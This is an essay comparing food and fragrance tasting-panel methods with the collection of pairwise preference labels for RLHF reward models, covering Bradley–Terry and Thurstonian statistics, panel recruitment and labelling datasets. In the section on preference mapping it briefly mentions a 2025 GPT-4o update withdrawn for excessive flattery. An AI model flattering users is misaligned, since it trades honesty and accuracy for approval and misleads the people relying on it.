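# What food and fragrance tasting panels teach about collecting pairwise preference labels

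## How tasting tests and preference labels work

Sensory evaluation means measuring products through people's senses. Food, drink and fragrance companies use it to find out whether anyone notices a changed recipe, what the new version is like and whether customers want it. Lawless (2013), in *Quantitative Sensory Analysis*, traces the methods to manufacturers who needed to lower the risk of decisions such as whether to sell a new product.

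AI developers ask people a similar question when they collect preference labels. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and records which one is better. The developer uses many thousands of these choices to train a separate model, called a reward model, to score new responses without a person. The developer then uses those scores to train the model that writes the responses. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

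Tasting tests and preference labeling also share an equation. Most reward models are based on the Bradley-Terry formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Bradley (1982) recalled in *Paired Comparisons* that his interest in the subject arose from sensory testing, and one example in the 1952 paper involved two tasters who disagreed about roast pork.

### Three kinds of tasting test

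*Sensory Analysis and Consumer Research in New Meat Products Development* (Ruiz-Capillas, Herrero and colleagues, 2021) divides traditional sensory tests into two groups: analytic tests, which measure whether samples differ or how strong a named property is, and hedonic tests, which measure what people like or prefer. Textbooks usually count three groups because the two kinds of analytic test are quite different.

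The simplest family of tests measures only whether people can tell products apart, not which one they prefer. In a triangle test, an assessor (a selected and trained member of a sensory panel) gets three coded cups, two of which hold the same product, and has to pick the odd one out. Someone who tastes no difference still has to pick, and will be right a third of the time, so the analyst checks whether there are more correct answers than guessing would produce. Among 60 assessors, guessing gives about 20 correct answers. By the formula in Lawless's book, the panel needs at least 27 before the analyst can conclude, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, that some people can tell the products apart. *Fast likelihood evaluation for multivariate sensory discrimination models* (2026) lists the triangle test and the duo-trio test, in which the assessor matches one of two samples to a reference,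 as still standard in studies of colour, taste and smell and in factory quality control.

A triangle test can show that two products differ, but not how. To find out how, a company keeps a descriptive panel, typically eight to twelve assessors who have learned a common vocabulary. Lawless prints a ballot for peanut butter with 19 scales, on which the assessor marks qualities such as how brown the sample looks, how strong its roasted aroma is, how much it sticks, and how bitter an aftertaste it leaves. Trainers define the words with reference samples. On one intensity scale that some panels share, a 2% sugar solution represents a 2. The ballot does not measure liking, and a panel removes any terms that express likes or dislikes when it draws up its list.

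Hedonic tests use consumers, meaning untrained people who use the product. Companies exclude trained assessors because training changes how a person judges. A maker of sweetened breakfast cereal might recruit a hundred or more people who eat it regularly, serve each a bowl labeled with a code number, and ask for a rating on a nine-point scale that the US Army developed, from "dislike extremely" to "like extremely". The other common hedonic test, the paired preference test, is the food industry's closest equivalent to collecting preference labels. Each consumer tries two samples and says which they prefer.

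### A paired preference test from start to finish

*Standard Test Method for Paired Preference Test* (2012), from the industrial standards body ASTM, includes a worked example about a chocolate-flavoured milk alternative. A drinks maker has developed a new chocolate flavour that costs less than its current one. A descriptive panel has found the new flavour sweeter and more chocolatey, and the developers expect drinkers to prefer it. The company wants to check this before it pays for tests in people's homes.

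The company recruits people who already use this kind of drink. The number it needs depends on three values it sets beforehand. Here it accepts a 5% risk of declaring a preference that does not exist and a 1% risk of missing a real one, and it only looks for preferences shared by at least 70% of people. For these values, ASTM's tables give a minimum of 94 people. Detecting smaller preferences takes far more people. Even if the company accepted a 20% risk of missing the preference, it would need 158 people to detect a 60:40 split and 620 to detect a 55:45 split.

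Staff pour the drinks out of sight, in identical cups and identical amounts, and mark each cup with a random three-digit number. Half the consumers taste the new flavour first, and the other half taste the current one first. Each then answers one question: which do you prefer? The standard advises against further questions, except an invitation to comment at the end, because the first answer may bias later ones. In this example the company also forces a choice, so a consumer with no preference picks a cup at random and can say so in the comments.

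Ninety-six people take part, so a flavour needs 57 votes to win. ASTM prints 38 votes for the new flavour and 67 for the current one, and concludes that consumers prefer the current one. Those counts add up to 105, so at least one of them is a misprint. If 38 is right, the current flavour got 58 votes, which may not be enough to support that conclusion. The threshold of 57 applies only to the flavour the company predicted would win, and it had predicted the new one. Without a prediction, a flavour would need 59 votes. In either case, the new flavour fell well short of 57 votes and should not go on to home testing.

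The current edition of ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Paired Preference Test* (2025) retains two warnings that apply to anyone collecting pairwise preferences. The test does not directly measure how strong a preference is. Its result always depends on who took part, because preference is not a property of the product in the way that hue is.

### From a label to a reward model

A reward model is usually a language model with a changed final stage, so that it reads a prompt and a response and puts out one number, the score. No annotator ever supplies that number. The developer has only choices, and needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model:

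P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of responses A and B, and P is the probability that an annotator picks A. Equal scores give 50%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible, which amounts to making this quantity, the loss, as small as possible across all the labels:

loss = −log P(chosen over rejected)

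Suppose the reward model currently gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2. The gap is 1, and the formula predicts that annotators will pick A 73% of the time. If the annotator picks A, the loss is 0.31 and training pushes the two scores a little further apart. If the annotator picks B, the loss is 1.31 and training pushes the scores towards each other 2.7 times as hard. This ratio grows quickly with the gap. At a gap of 3 it is 20, so a careless click for B on such an easy pair changes the reward model more than a careful click for A.

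For a single pair considered alone, the best gap is the one at which the prediction matches the share of people who chose each side. If three in four annotators pick A, that gap is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. If everyone picks A, there is no best gap, because the loss keeps shrinking as the gap grows. A large gap therefore reflects how consistently people chose A, not necessarily how much more they liked it.

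The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both changes nothing, so the choices alone cannot teach the reward model whether either response is good. The European Sensory Network's *Guidelines for Consumer Testing* likewise warns that a consumer may prefer one product to another and find both unacceptable. Lambert similarly writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen response is often not correct, only better than the other one.

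The formula also assumes that one set of scores fits every taster, and the roast pork data show how that can fail. Two tasters compared meat from pigs on three diets, five times for each pair of diets. When Bradley fits the model to both tasters together, the second diet has a 63% probability of beating the first. Fitting each taster separately gives 90% for one and 36% for the other, so the pooled figure describes neither. Bradley found that the model usually fitted food data well, but that where it failed, one of the products often had a characteristic the others lacked. This is a slight concern for text, because one response may contain a table, a joke or a refusal and the other may not.

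### Thurstone's model and d-prime

Sensory scientists more often work with an older model, which the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927. Thurstone's idea was that the same drink does not taste exactly the same at every sip. Each sip produces a sensation somewhere around an average, with the spread of a bell curve, and the taster picks whichever sample happened to give the stronger sensation. The distance between the two averages, measured in units of that spread, is called d-prime and written d′. The difference between two noisy sensations is noisier than either one, by a factor of √2, so the probability of picking the sample with the higher average is

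P = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the share of the bell curve that lies below a given point. If d′ is 1, then d′/√2 is 0.71, and 76% of the curve lies below that. Two samples that sit one unit of perceptual noise apart therefore produce a 76% choice rate.

D-prime lets an analyst compare results from tests of different designs. At a d-prime of 1, an assessor asked to pick the sweeter of two samples will be right 76% of the time. A triangle test of the same two samples yields only about 42% correct answers, against 33% from guessing. An analyst who compared only the raw percentages would wrongly conclude that the products were more alike in the triangle test. *Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR* (Christensen, 2023) covers four common designs and the software to analyse them.

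Thurstone's model works just as well for preference, with liking in place of sweetness, and it can then be compared directly with Bradley–Terry. The last column below gives the score gap at which a reward model would predict the same choice rate.

| d′ | Share choosing the better-liked sample | Equivalent Bradley–Terry score gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 64% | 0.57 |
| 1 | 76% | 1.15 |
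| 2 | 92% | 2.46 |
| 3 | 98% | 4.06 |

The two columns of numbers are nearly proportional until one option is chosen much more often than the other. Bradley reports that the models give very similar results in practice, and cites a comparison that used typewriter carbon paper. An auditor can read a score gap of a little over 1 as roughly one unit of d-prime, if the reward model's predictions match annotators' choices.

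### A documented labelling run

Little is published about current labelling practice, which makes it hard to compare with these procedures. Lambert calls data collection one of the most opaque parts of RLHF and writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect them. For the latest models, even the split between human and AI labels is unknown. One reason is that the default terms of companies that supply annotators often forbid buyers to publish the results. Another reason is presumably commercial. Lambert puts a small contract at around $500,000, with labels delivered in weekly batches over about six weeks.

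By Lambert's account, the largest recent human preference datasets released with a model come from the chip company NVIDIA. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them in enough detail to audit. The dataset contains 40,476 pairs of responses, and more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions worked on it through two contractors, Scale AI and Translated. Most prompts came from real conversations with chatbots, and two different models from a pool of 17 answered each one. Science questions went to people with relevant degrees, programming questions to people who had worked as software engineers, and questions in 13 languages other than English to fluent speakers.

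Three to five annotators judged each pair independently. Under the guidelines, each annotator first rates both responses from 1 to 5 on correctness, coherence, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness, and explains each helpfulness rating in 50 to 250 words. The annotator then states a preference on a six-point scale, on which either response can be slightly better, better or much better than the other, and justifies it in 10 to 50 words. Annotators can't choose a tie, but they can declare that neither response is valid. They may look up facts with a search engine but may not consult a language model. Afterwards the team kept the three most similar judgements on each pair, dropped pairs on which even those three were far apart, and trained reward models on the rest with a version of the Bradley–Terry loss that gives stronger preferences more weight.

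Wang and colleagues ask for a preference last, after ten ratings, and tell annotators to keep it consistent with the helpfulness ratings they have just given. Each annotator therefore does the work of both a descriptive assessor and a consumer in one sitting, which would seem odd to someone used to running consumer tests. In ASTM's example, consumers with no preference pick at random, and their picks cancel out over many people. Wang and colleagues instead ask annotators who consider two responses tied to mark the shorter one as slightly better. Those picks do not cancel out, and a reward model can learn from them that shorter is better. The developer may want that, but the labels for ties then record the developer's preference rather than the annotators'.

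### Where the comparison is weak

Many tasting-room precautions deal with the physical effects of tasting. The sample ballot for a triangle test in Lawless includes instructions to eat a bite of cracker and rinse before every sample. Bradley (1953), in *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*, gave taste fatigue as a reason to compare only a few samples at a time. Reading also tires people, but it affects their attention rather than their palate, and it leaves no aftertaste that has to fade before the next pair. Annotators can also reread the first response unchanged, whereas a cooling drink is slightly different by the second sip. But a sample can also change how people judge the others by giving them something to compare against. Bradley quotes two food researchers who saw a wide difference between the scores of two samples shrink whenever tasters got a third,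 better sample with them. Similarly, a reader who has just seen an excellent answer could easily see less difference between two mediocre ones.

A deeper difference is that responses can be false. People can't be mistaken about which chocolate drink they prefer, but an annotator who prefers a response that names the wrong football champion is mistaken, however many others agree. In an example from the HelpSteer3 guidelines, one response correctly says that Spain won the 2024 European Championship but gets the date and city wrong, while the other gets the date and city right but names England. Annotators should favour the first, because the user asked who won. Wang and colleagues found words related to correctness in 49% of the written justifications, and in 62% of those for science questions, using a keyword count that probably misses some. Preference labelling is partly an analytic test,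 with right answers. Sampling more consumers gives a better estimate of what people like, but adding annotators who share a misconception doesn't correct it.

Reading is also slower than tasting, which takes seconds per sip. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the average response is 1,695 characters long and the conversation before it averages 2,638, so comparing two responses means reading about 6,000 characters. In English that is roughly a thousand words, or four minutes at an ordinary pace, not counting time spent looking things up or writing. Annotators can be tempted to skim, a problem with no real counterpart in tasting.

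The drinks maker asked 96 people to judge one pair, while NVIDIA had three to five people judge each of 40,476 pairs. At 96 judgements per pair, NVIDIA would have needed almost 3.9 million judgements. If annotators have no real preference, three will still all agree one time in four, and five will all agree about 6% of the time, so even a unanimous five would fail the 5% standard that a food company applies to a single pair. Reward model training gets round this by pooling information across thousands of different pairs, on the assumption that errors on one pair are unrelated to errors on the next. Errors that consistently favour one kind of response, such as the one on the left or the more confident one, break that assumption, and collecting more pairs does not remove them.

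## Choosing between trained assessors and ordinary users

Food companies ask only consumers which product they like, and leave ratings of attributes such as astringency to trained assessors. Lawless derives this separation from the "central dogma" of sensory evaluation, which is that the test has to match the question and each test needs a particular kind of person. A descriptive panel is a measuring instrument, so its members need normal senses and a lot of training but don't have to be customers. Companies don't screen consumers for sensory acuity in hedonic tests, which measure liking.

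One reason for the separation is that training changes people. An assessor who has spent weeks learning to score peanut butter for oxidation will notice a faint staleness that most buyers miss, and may well mind it more. Lawless warns that a descriptive panel can become so discriminating that it finds differences of no importance to consumers. The other reason is that descriptive panels are small. If a company drew 12 people at random from a market where 60% prefer product A, A would fail to get a majority about one time in three. A descriptive panel also isn't a random sample, because the company picked its members for their senses, vocabulary and free time.

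AI developers can also use both trained assessors and ordinary users as judges. If an answer about tenancy relies on a repealed statute, a lawyer can spot the error, while a tenant can say whether the answer was clear and useful. The developer needs both judgments, but a single click on "A is better" cannot record them separately.

### How companies train assessors

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes rules for both trained assessors and ordinary users. ISO 8586 covers assessors. Its second edition, *Sensory analysis* (2023), replaced the 2012 edition and describes four levels of assessor: naive, screened, trained and expert.

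A company can recruit candidates for a trained panel from its own staff or from outside. Staff are nearby and better at keeping results confidential, but they know the products, and ISO advises against using anyone too closely involved with the ones being tested. Outsiders have to be available when the panel meets. ISO's *Sensory analysis* (2022), a draft of the current edition, warns that this can bring in a disproportionate number of students and of retired and unemployed people. That matters little for a panel trained to measure products, but it would be a serious fault in a sample of customers.

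Candidates then take tests of colour vision, taste, smell and texture, and of how well they can describe a sensation. Many fail. In the draft's example, a company that wants a descriptive panel of 12 may have to screen 70 or more people and should train at least 18.

Training starts with detecting a faint stimulus and telling weak samples from strong ones. Assessors then practise describing samples and using scales before working on the type of product they will judge. Meanwhile, trainers include blind samples to check whether each person gives the same score twice and whether the scores fall within an agreed range of everyone else's. Lawless notes that people who score too high or too low may get more training. BSI's *Sensory analysis*, a guide to monitoring such panels, counts the ability to reproduce another panel's results as part of good performance. Panels therefore treat an assessor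 who disagrees with the rest as out of calibration by default.

### How companies recruit consumers

The rules for hedonic tests, set out in ISO 11136, are nearly the opposite. The current edition is ISO's *Sensory analysis* (2014), with an amendment from 2020. A project to revise it failed in November 2025, according to *ISO/NP 11136* (2025), a listing from Serbia's standards institute, ISS.

ISO considers spontaneous reactions essential and excludes trained consumers because they are likely to differ systematically from the people the company wants to learn about. It also advises against using the manufacturer's own staff, who may recognise the product and favour it. Recruiters have to word their questionnaire so that applicants can't work out which answers will get them in. They should wait at least three months before asking the same person to test the same product again, and they have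 to record which tests each person took part in. These rules are meant to prevent what ISO calls "consumer professionalizing", in which someone who takes part in enough taste tests gradually becomes a sort of untrained assessor.

A hedonic test needs at least 60 consumers, or 100 if the laboratory lacks the information to calculate a number. The calculated number is often higher. ISO's amendment *Sensory analysis* (2020) calculates that a company needs 259 people for a 90% chance of detecting a 60:40 preference. A laboratory that can't test that many may go down to 100 if the client accepts the loss of statistical power, but the test would then miss that preference about half the time.

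| Panel | Who takes part | Typical size | What they report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference testing | Often employees, sometimes screened for sensory acuity | 40–80 | Whether the samples differ |
| Descriptive | Screened and trained assessors | 8–12 | How strong each named property is |
| Hedonic | Regular users of the product, untrained | 100 or more | How much they like it, or which they prefer |

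Under ISO's rules, people who label AI responses for a living no longer count as consumers. Annotators for NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference dataset made an average of only 20 to 30 judgements each. But the contractors who supplied them also work for other developers, so an annotator who is new to one project may have labelled thousands of responses on others.

### Giving reasons can change what people like

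Asking annotators to think hard and explain themselves, as most labelling projects do, can backfire. The best-known evidence comes from Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*. In their first study, 49 college students tasted and rated five strawberry jams, but only some of them analysed why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it. The jams had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th out of 45 in a *Consumer Reports* test by seven trained sensory panelists, according to the video journal JoVE's protocol for repeating the experiment.

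The ratings of students who gave no reasons had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.11, or almost none, for students who gave reasons. Wilson and Schooler argue that people asked for reasons focus on whatever is easy to put into words, such as lumpiness, and then rate the jam by that.

The second study, in which 243 students chose college courses, is closer to a labelling form. Some students analysed their reasons, while others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than a control group's did. Unlike analysing reasons, evaluating every attribute seems to have worsened choices by pulling the students' judgements towards the middle, so that they saw less difference between good and bad courses.

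A sensory scientist would object to judging the students in the jam study against the experts. Those experts were trained panelists deciding which jam was best, which the food industry tells trained panelists not to do. Students who disagreed with them may simply have had different tastes, or may even have reached a better-informed opinion. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) addressed this objection by letting students choose a poster to take home and measuring their satisfaction some weeks later. Students who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied with their choice. This is better evidence because it compares people with their own later opinion. This finding is separate from the bolder claim that people decide better when something distracts them from thinking at all. Nieuwenstein and van Rijn (2012) report in *The unconscious thought advantage* that this claim has often failed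 to replicate.

Food researchers have found a milder version of this problem in questionnaires. *The effect of attribute questions on overall liking ratings* (Popper, Rosenstock and colleagues, 2004) compared consumers who rated only their overall liking with those who also answered questions about particular attributes. The extra questions could shift the overall rating. "Just about right" questions, which ask whether there is too much or too little of an attribute, had more effect than questions about how strong the attribute was. This is probably because asking whether a dessert is too sweet invites people to look for a fault.

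How much of this applies to text depends on what the annotator is judging. For tone or style, the jam result is a fair warning. For facts, giving reasons probably helps, since an annotator who has to explain why an answer is correct is more likely to check it. NVIDIA's annotators explain their helpfulness ratings before they state a preference, much like the students who gave reasons. That order seems right for a physics question, but for a wedding toast it would be safer to record the preference first. Written reasons are also weaker evidence of what drove a choice than they look. When Hall, Johansson and Tärning (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, secretly swapped the jam or tea that shoppers had chosen, the shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps.

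### Consumers as describers

The rule against asking consumers for descriptions is weaker than the rule against asking assessors what they like. Worch, Lê and Punter (2010), in *How reliable are the consumers?*, had a trained panel of 12 and a group of about 100 untrained consumers rate the same 12 perfumes on the same attributes. The two groups' ratings showed very similar differences between the perfumes. Ares and Varela (2017), in *Trained vs. consumer panels for analytical testing*, used results of this kind to argue that companies should stop treating trained panels as the only option for descriptive work. Consumers are less precise, but a large group partly makes up for this because individual errors average out.

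For *Comparison of Check-All-That-Apply and Adapted-Pivot-Test methods*, Nougarede, Diot and colleagues (2023) served white wines to about 65 agronomy students with no particular training and asked them to tick whichever of 17 words applied. The students had come up with the words themselves in an earlier session. Once the group reached about 50 people, the link between wines and words was statistically clear. One wine appeared twice under different codes, and the students described it almost identically both times.

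In a second session the students had a reference wine beside each sample and ticked the words that applied more to the sample than to the reference. This worked much worse, and even 60 people produced no clear link. The form may have been part of the problem, because it had a box for "more" but none for "less", and the students also had twice as much to drink. Still, the result is relevant to anyone who collects descriptions and comparisons on the same screen, because a direct comparison is a good way to find out which of two samples people prefer but may not be a good way to get each one described.

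Ordinary users' descriptions are useful where their errors cancel out. If a hundred users each tick "too long" or "condescending" somewhat carelessly, the totals will still be informative. But a factual misconception that most users share will not average out, so a developer could reasonably leave tone, clarity and length to users and have trained assessors judge correctness.

### Joining liking to description

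Companies usually connect assessors' descriptions to consumers' liking scores through external preference mapping. The analyst describes each product by the panel's ratings, then uses regression to estimate how consumers' liking rises or falls with each property. The method is called "external" because the descriptions come from outside the liking data.

Suppose a developer has eight responses to the same question. A trained panel rates each one from 0 to 10 for accuracy, length and warmth, and a hundred users rate how much they like it from 1 to 9. The figures below are invented, and every panel rating is either 2 or 8 to keep the arithmetic simple.

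| Response | Accuracy | Length | Warmth | Users' average liking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 6.1 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4.3 |
| 6 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 6.7 |

The four accurate responses have an average liking of 6.3 and the four inaccurate ones 3.3. Six points of accuracy are therefore worth three points of liking, or 0.5 each. The same sums for the other two columns give −0.1 per point of length and 0.2 per point of warmth, so the fitted equation is

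liking = 1.8 + 0.5 × accuracy − 0.1 × length + 0.2 × warmth

The equation predicts 6.6 for response 8, and the users gave it 6.7. The developer can act on this equation, because it implies that cutting a response's length rating by five points would please users about as much as raising its accuracy rating by one point.

In real data, longer responses often contain more correct detail, and if length and accuracy always rise together, a regression cannot separate their effects on users' preferences. The developer has to choose or write responses in which the properties vary separately. Food analysts usually have many attributes and only a few products, so they first combine the attributes into two or three dimensions. They may also add squared terms because people often prefer a moderate amount of an attribute, as must be true of length. They usually fit the equation to each consumer separately,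 since an average can hide groups with opposed tastes.

The method also works with preference labels. The analyst replaces each response's score in the Bradley–Terry model with a weighted sum of its panel ratings, and estimates the weights from the choices. Suppose the weights are again 0.5 for accuracy, −0.1 for length and 0.2 for warmth. If response A is two points more accurate than B, three points longer and one point less warm, its score is higher by 1.0 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.5, and the model predicts that 62% of people will choose A.

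The accuracy weight reflects both how much users care about accuracy and how often they notice errors. If the responses contained errors that only a pharmacist would catch, the weight would fall towards zero, even though accuracy would still matter. Under the equation, five extra points of warmth also make up for two lost points of accuracy. That may describe what users like, but it doesn't mean the developer should make that trade, as OpenAI learned in 2025 when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that had become too flattering.

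On NVIDIA's form, the same annotator rates the properties of the responses and gives the preference. Someone who enjoys a response may rate it as more correct without meaning to, and the regression would then suggest that people value correctness even if they were responding to charm. If separate groups give the ratings and the preferences, an annotator's preference can't influence the ratings used to explain it.

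### Who labels AI responses

Early labelling projects chose their annotators in different ways. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to label data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company chose them using a screening test that, among other things, compared their rankings of responses with the researchers' own. It then gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions as they worked. This closely resembles setting up a descriptive panel. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, where random clicking would give 50%.

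OpenAI also hired a second group from the same suppliers, without the screening test, to check whether the results depended on the people who had produced the training data. The people in this group agreed with one another about 77% of the time. There is no sign in these figures that screening improved agreement, but they don't establish that screening is useless, because the two groups may not have judged equally difficult comparisons.

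Anthropic's approach was closer to consumer testing. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) largely let crowdworkers decide what counted as helpful and did not filter them by agreement. The crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time.

Whether 63% agreement is a bad result depends on whether the crowdworkers were serving as assessors or as consumers. It would mean they were badly calibrated as assessors, but consumers need not share the researchers' taste, and a food company would learn little from comparing its customers with its laboratory staff. It is hard to treat the crowdworkers as consumers, though, because Anthropic did not recruit them to represent its users, and an agreement rate alone cannot distinguish different tastes from careless work. Wang and colleagues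 class the resulting dataset as low in quality and attribute this to limited quality controls on crowdworkers and a narrow choice of relatively weak models to write the responses.

Since then the documented projects have moved towards trained assessors. NVIDIA's first HelpSteer dataset, from 2023, used only annotators who had taken a training course and passed preliminary assignments. HelpSteer3-Preference added requirements for degrees, work experience and fluency for its specialist subsets. Wang and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025 although they had the strongest models, which suggests that the specialists' labels were worth paying for.

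A degree, however, differs from the qualifications in ISO 8586. It shows that someone once passed exams in chemistry, but not whether they can spot an error in a confident paragraph about chemistry. A food company would test that ability directly, using samples that contain a known fault. A developer can do the same by planting a few errors in otherwise good responses and admitting the people who find them.

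Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for HelpSteer3-Preference, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They calculated it after filtering out the judgements and pairs with the most disagreement, and they list that filtering among the reasons for the high figure. Because the figure describes the cleaned data, comparing it with OpenAI's older figure of 73% doesn't show that annotators have improved.

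Rubrics take the move towards analytic testing further. A rubric lists specific criteria for one prompt, such as whether the response tells the user to call an ambulance, and gives each a set number of points. For *HealthBench* (2025), an OpenAI test of medical answers, 262 doctors wrote criteria for 5,000 conversations, and a language model checked which ones each response met. Other developers use such scores as rewards in training. A rubric resembles a descriptive ballot because each line covers one named thing. However, the doctors' judgement determines the point values, and so how much an ambulance warning counts relative to a clear explanation, whereas preference mapping would estimate such weights from what users like. I expect few people would object to this for medical safety, but it is harder to justify for humour.

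### What a single label measures

In sensory science terms, the ordinary preference label is arguably neither an analytic nor a hedonic measurement. In an analytic test, assessors judge a named property, whereas preference annotators judge which response is "better", a mix of accuracy, length, tone and much else that each annotator weighs differently. In a hedonic test, users report what they like, but the annotator is usually not the user. Someone else wrote the prompt, and the developer's guidelines give annotators training that ordinary consumers lack and may tell them to set their own taste aside.

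The developer can reply that the label is meant to measure which response comes closer to a specification, not which one people like more. The food industry also has judges who work to a specification. Butter graders and coffee cuppers score products for overall quality against a written standard, and buyers rely on them. A developer who wants a model to admit uncertainty or refuse certain requests has good reason to have responses judged against a standard, since users might well prefer a model that did neither.

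Companies can also improve a product by following a trained panel's scores alone. In *Expert-Guided Bayesian Optimization for Sustainable Protein Design*, Thomas, Zaverdinos and colleagues (2026) adjusted the recipes of two plant-based dairy products over ten rounds each and raised the trained panel's scores by 29% and 26%. The procedure resembles training a model against a reward. It works well when the company already knows its target, such as the taste of real dairy, but the company needs a separate test to learn whether shoppers will like the result.

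I think this defence succeeds where the guidelines settle the answer. If a correct winner matters more than a correct date under the guidelines, an annotator who follows them is making an analytic judgement, and one who ignores them is wrong. But the guidelines may not cover a choice between two equally correct responses, one chatty and one dry. The annotator then uses personal taste, and the developer has collected a hedonic response from someone it never recruited as a consumer. Both kinds of label go into the dataset in the same format.

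An auditor can estimate how much the guidelines determine annotators' judgements by giving the same pairs to two separately trained groups. HelpSteer3-Preference hints at the differences this might reveal. Annotators from Scale AI most often called one response "better", the middle of three strengths, while judgements from Translated's annotators clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI may train its annotators, deliberately or not, to give firmer judgements. They also suggest that Translated's prompts were older and perhaps easier, so the responses differed less. Because the two companies never labelled the same pairs, nobody can tell which explanation is right. A few hundred shared pairs would have helped considerably to settle the question, which matters because NVIDIA's training method gives stronger preferences more weight.

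A developer who can pay for two groups should ask them different questions. Specialists who pass a qualifying test can judge correctness and adherence to the guidelines, one named property at a time. Users can say which response they prefer, without guidelines and ideally on their own prompts. A developer who can afford only one trained group can still get useful labels from it, but should describe them as judgements against the company's guidelines, not as people's preferences.

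## Wording the question, offering ties and testing with identical pairs

The wording of the question can change the results a great deal, even when the samples stay the same. In a triangle test of two drinks that differ in sweetness by a d-prime of 1, about 42% of judges correctly pick the odd one out. If the same judges have to pick the sweetest of three cups, two with the less sweet drink and one with the sweeter, about 63% will be right. The chance of guessing correctly is one in three in both tests.

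An analyst can correct for which question was asked by converting the results to d-prime. *Thurstonian Scaling for Sensory Discrimination Methods* (Bi and Kuesten, 2024) provides code that does this for ten kinds of test.

### Why the odd one out is harder to find

In 1953 Albert Byer and Dorothy Abrams found that tasters who picked the wrong cup as the odd one could often still tell which was stronger. Norman Gridgeman took up the puzzle in 1970, and it became known as the paradox of the discriminatory nondiscriminators. In 1979 the Dutch researcher Jan Frijters resolved it by showing that people use different decision rules when asked which cup is odd than when asked which is stronger.

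A judge can pick the sweetest of three cups by finding the strongest sensation, but picking the odd one out requires finding the two cups that taste most alike and choosing the other. If the two weaker cups happen to taste like a 3 and a 6 on some scale, and the sweeter cup like a 7, the judge will correctly name the 7 as the sweetest. But the 6 and the 7 are closest together, so the same judge will wrongly name the 3 as the odd one out.

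*Three-stimulus procedures in olfactory psychophysics* (Frijters, 1980) tested this explanation on 18 employees of a poultry research institute, who smelled paper strips dipped in a floral chemical. When the solutions differed about threefold in strength, the employees found the odd strip 54–57% of the time, the strongest 80% and the weakest 91%. They always answered the odd-one-out question first, so practice may have helped with the others. But after Frijters converted the answers at all six concentrations to d-prime, the distances did not differ significantly between questions.

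One advantage of the odd-one-out question is that the company doesn't need to know how its products differ. A drinks maker that asks only which cup is sweeter may miss a new aftertaste. But Frijters thought the usual wording was misleading because people often perceive all three samples as different. He suggested asking which two are most similar.

A preference question works like the strongest-of-three question, with liking in place of strength. In *Preference can be more powerful than detection of oddity as a test of discriminability* (1992), people got two samples of distilled water and one of tap water. They chose the tap water more consistently when asked which sample they preferred than when asked which was the odd one out. Geelhoed, Ennis and MacRae repeated the task with extra conditions in *Preference gives more consistent judgments than oddity*. The advantage disappeared when the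 preference task had the same decision structure as the odd-one-out task. Their results fit a model in which everyone perceives the same distance between the two waters and a quarter of people prefer distilled.

"Which response is better?" is therefore more sensitive than the odd-one-out question, but annotators have to decide for themselves what "better" means. Suppose that response A is more accurate than B by a d-prime of 1, and B is warmer than A by the same amount. If everyone judges accuracy, 76% will choose A. If 30% of annotators judge warmth instead, the share choosing A falls to 60%, and the chance that two annotators agree falls from 64% to 52%. The annotators still perceive the responses as clearly as before. An auditor who saw only the 52% might conclude that the annotators were careless or the responses nearly equal, when agreement fell because the question was ambiguous.

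A developer can avoid this by asking about accuracy and warmth separately. If it needs a single overall label, it can at least state which property takes priority. NVIDIA's guidelines, for example, treat the winner of a football tournament as more important than the date of the final.

### Whether to allow ties

When people have to choose between two samples, a nearly even split is hard to interpret. In an example from the market research magazine Quirk's, 45% of people prefer formulation B. A large minority may really like B, or most people may be unable to tell the formulations apart and be choosing at random. A "no preference" option could help, but the result would then also depend on how large a difference a person has to perceive before stating a preference, which is unknown.

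Bojesen Christensen, Lee and Brockhoff (2012), in *Estimation of the Thurstonian model for the 2-AC protocol*, deal with this by estimating a threshold, τ, along with d-prime. A judge whose two sensations differ by less than τ reports no preference. If A is the better-liked sample, the three probabilities are

P(prefers A) = Φ((d′ − τ)/√2)

P(prefers B) = Φ((−d′ − τ)/√2)

P(no preference) = 1 − P(prefers A) − P(prefers B)

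The number of ties depends on the judges' caution as well as on the samples, so two people with equally good palates can use the no-preference option very differently. Given two equally liked samples, a judge with a threshold of 0.36 will report no preference 20% of the time, and a judge with a threshold of 1 will do so 52% of the time.

Offering a "no difference" option need not distort the measured distance, as long as the analyst also estimates the threshold below which people choose it. In the salt-water experiment in *Corroborating the 2-AFC and 2-AC Thurstonian models* (2004), the average distance (d-prime) was 1.66 when people had to choose and 1.54 when they could answer "no difference".

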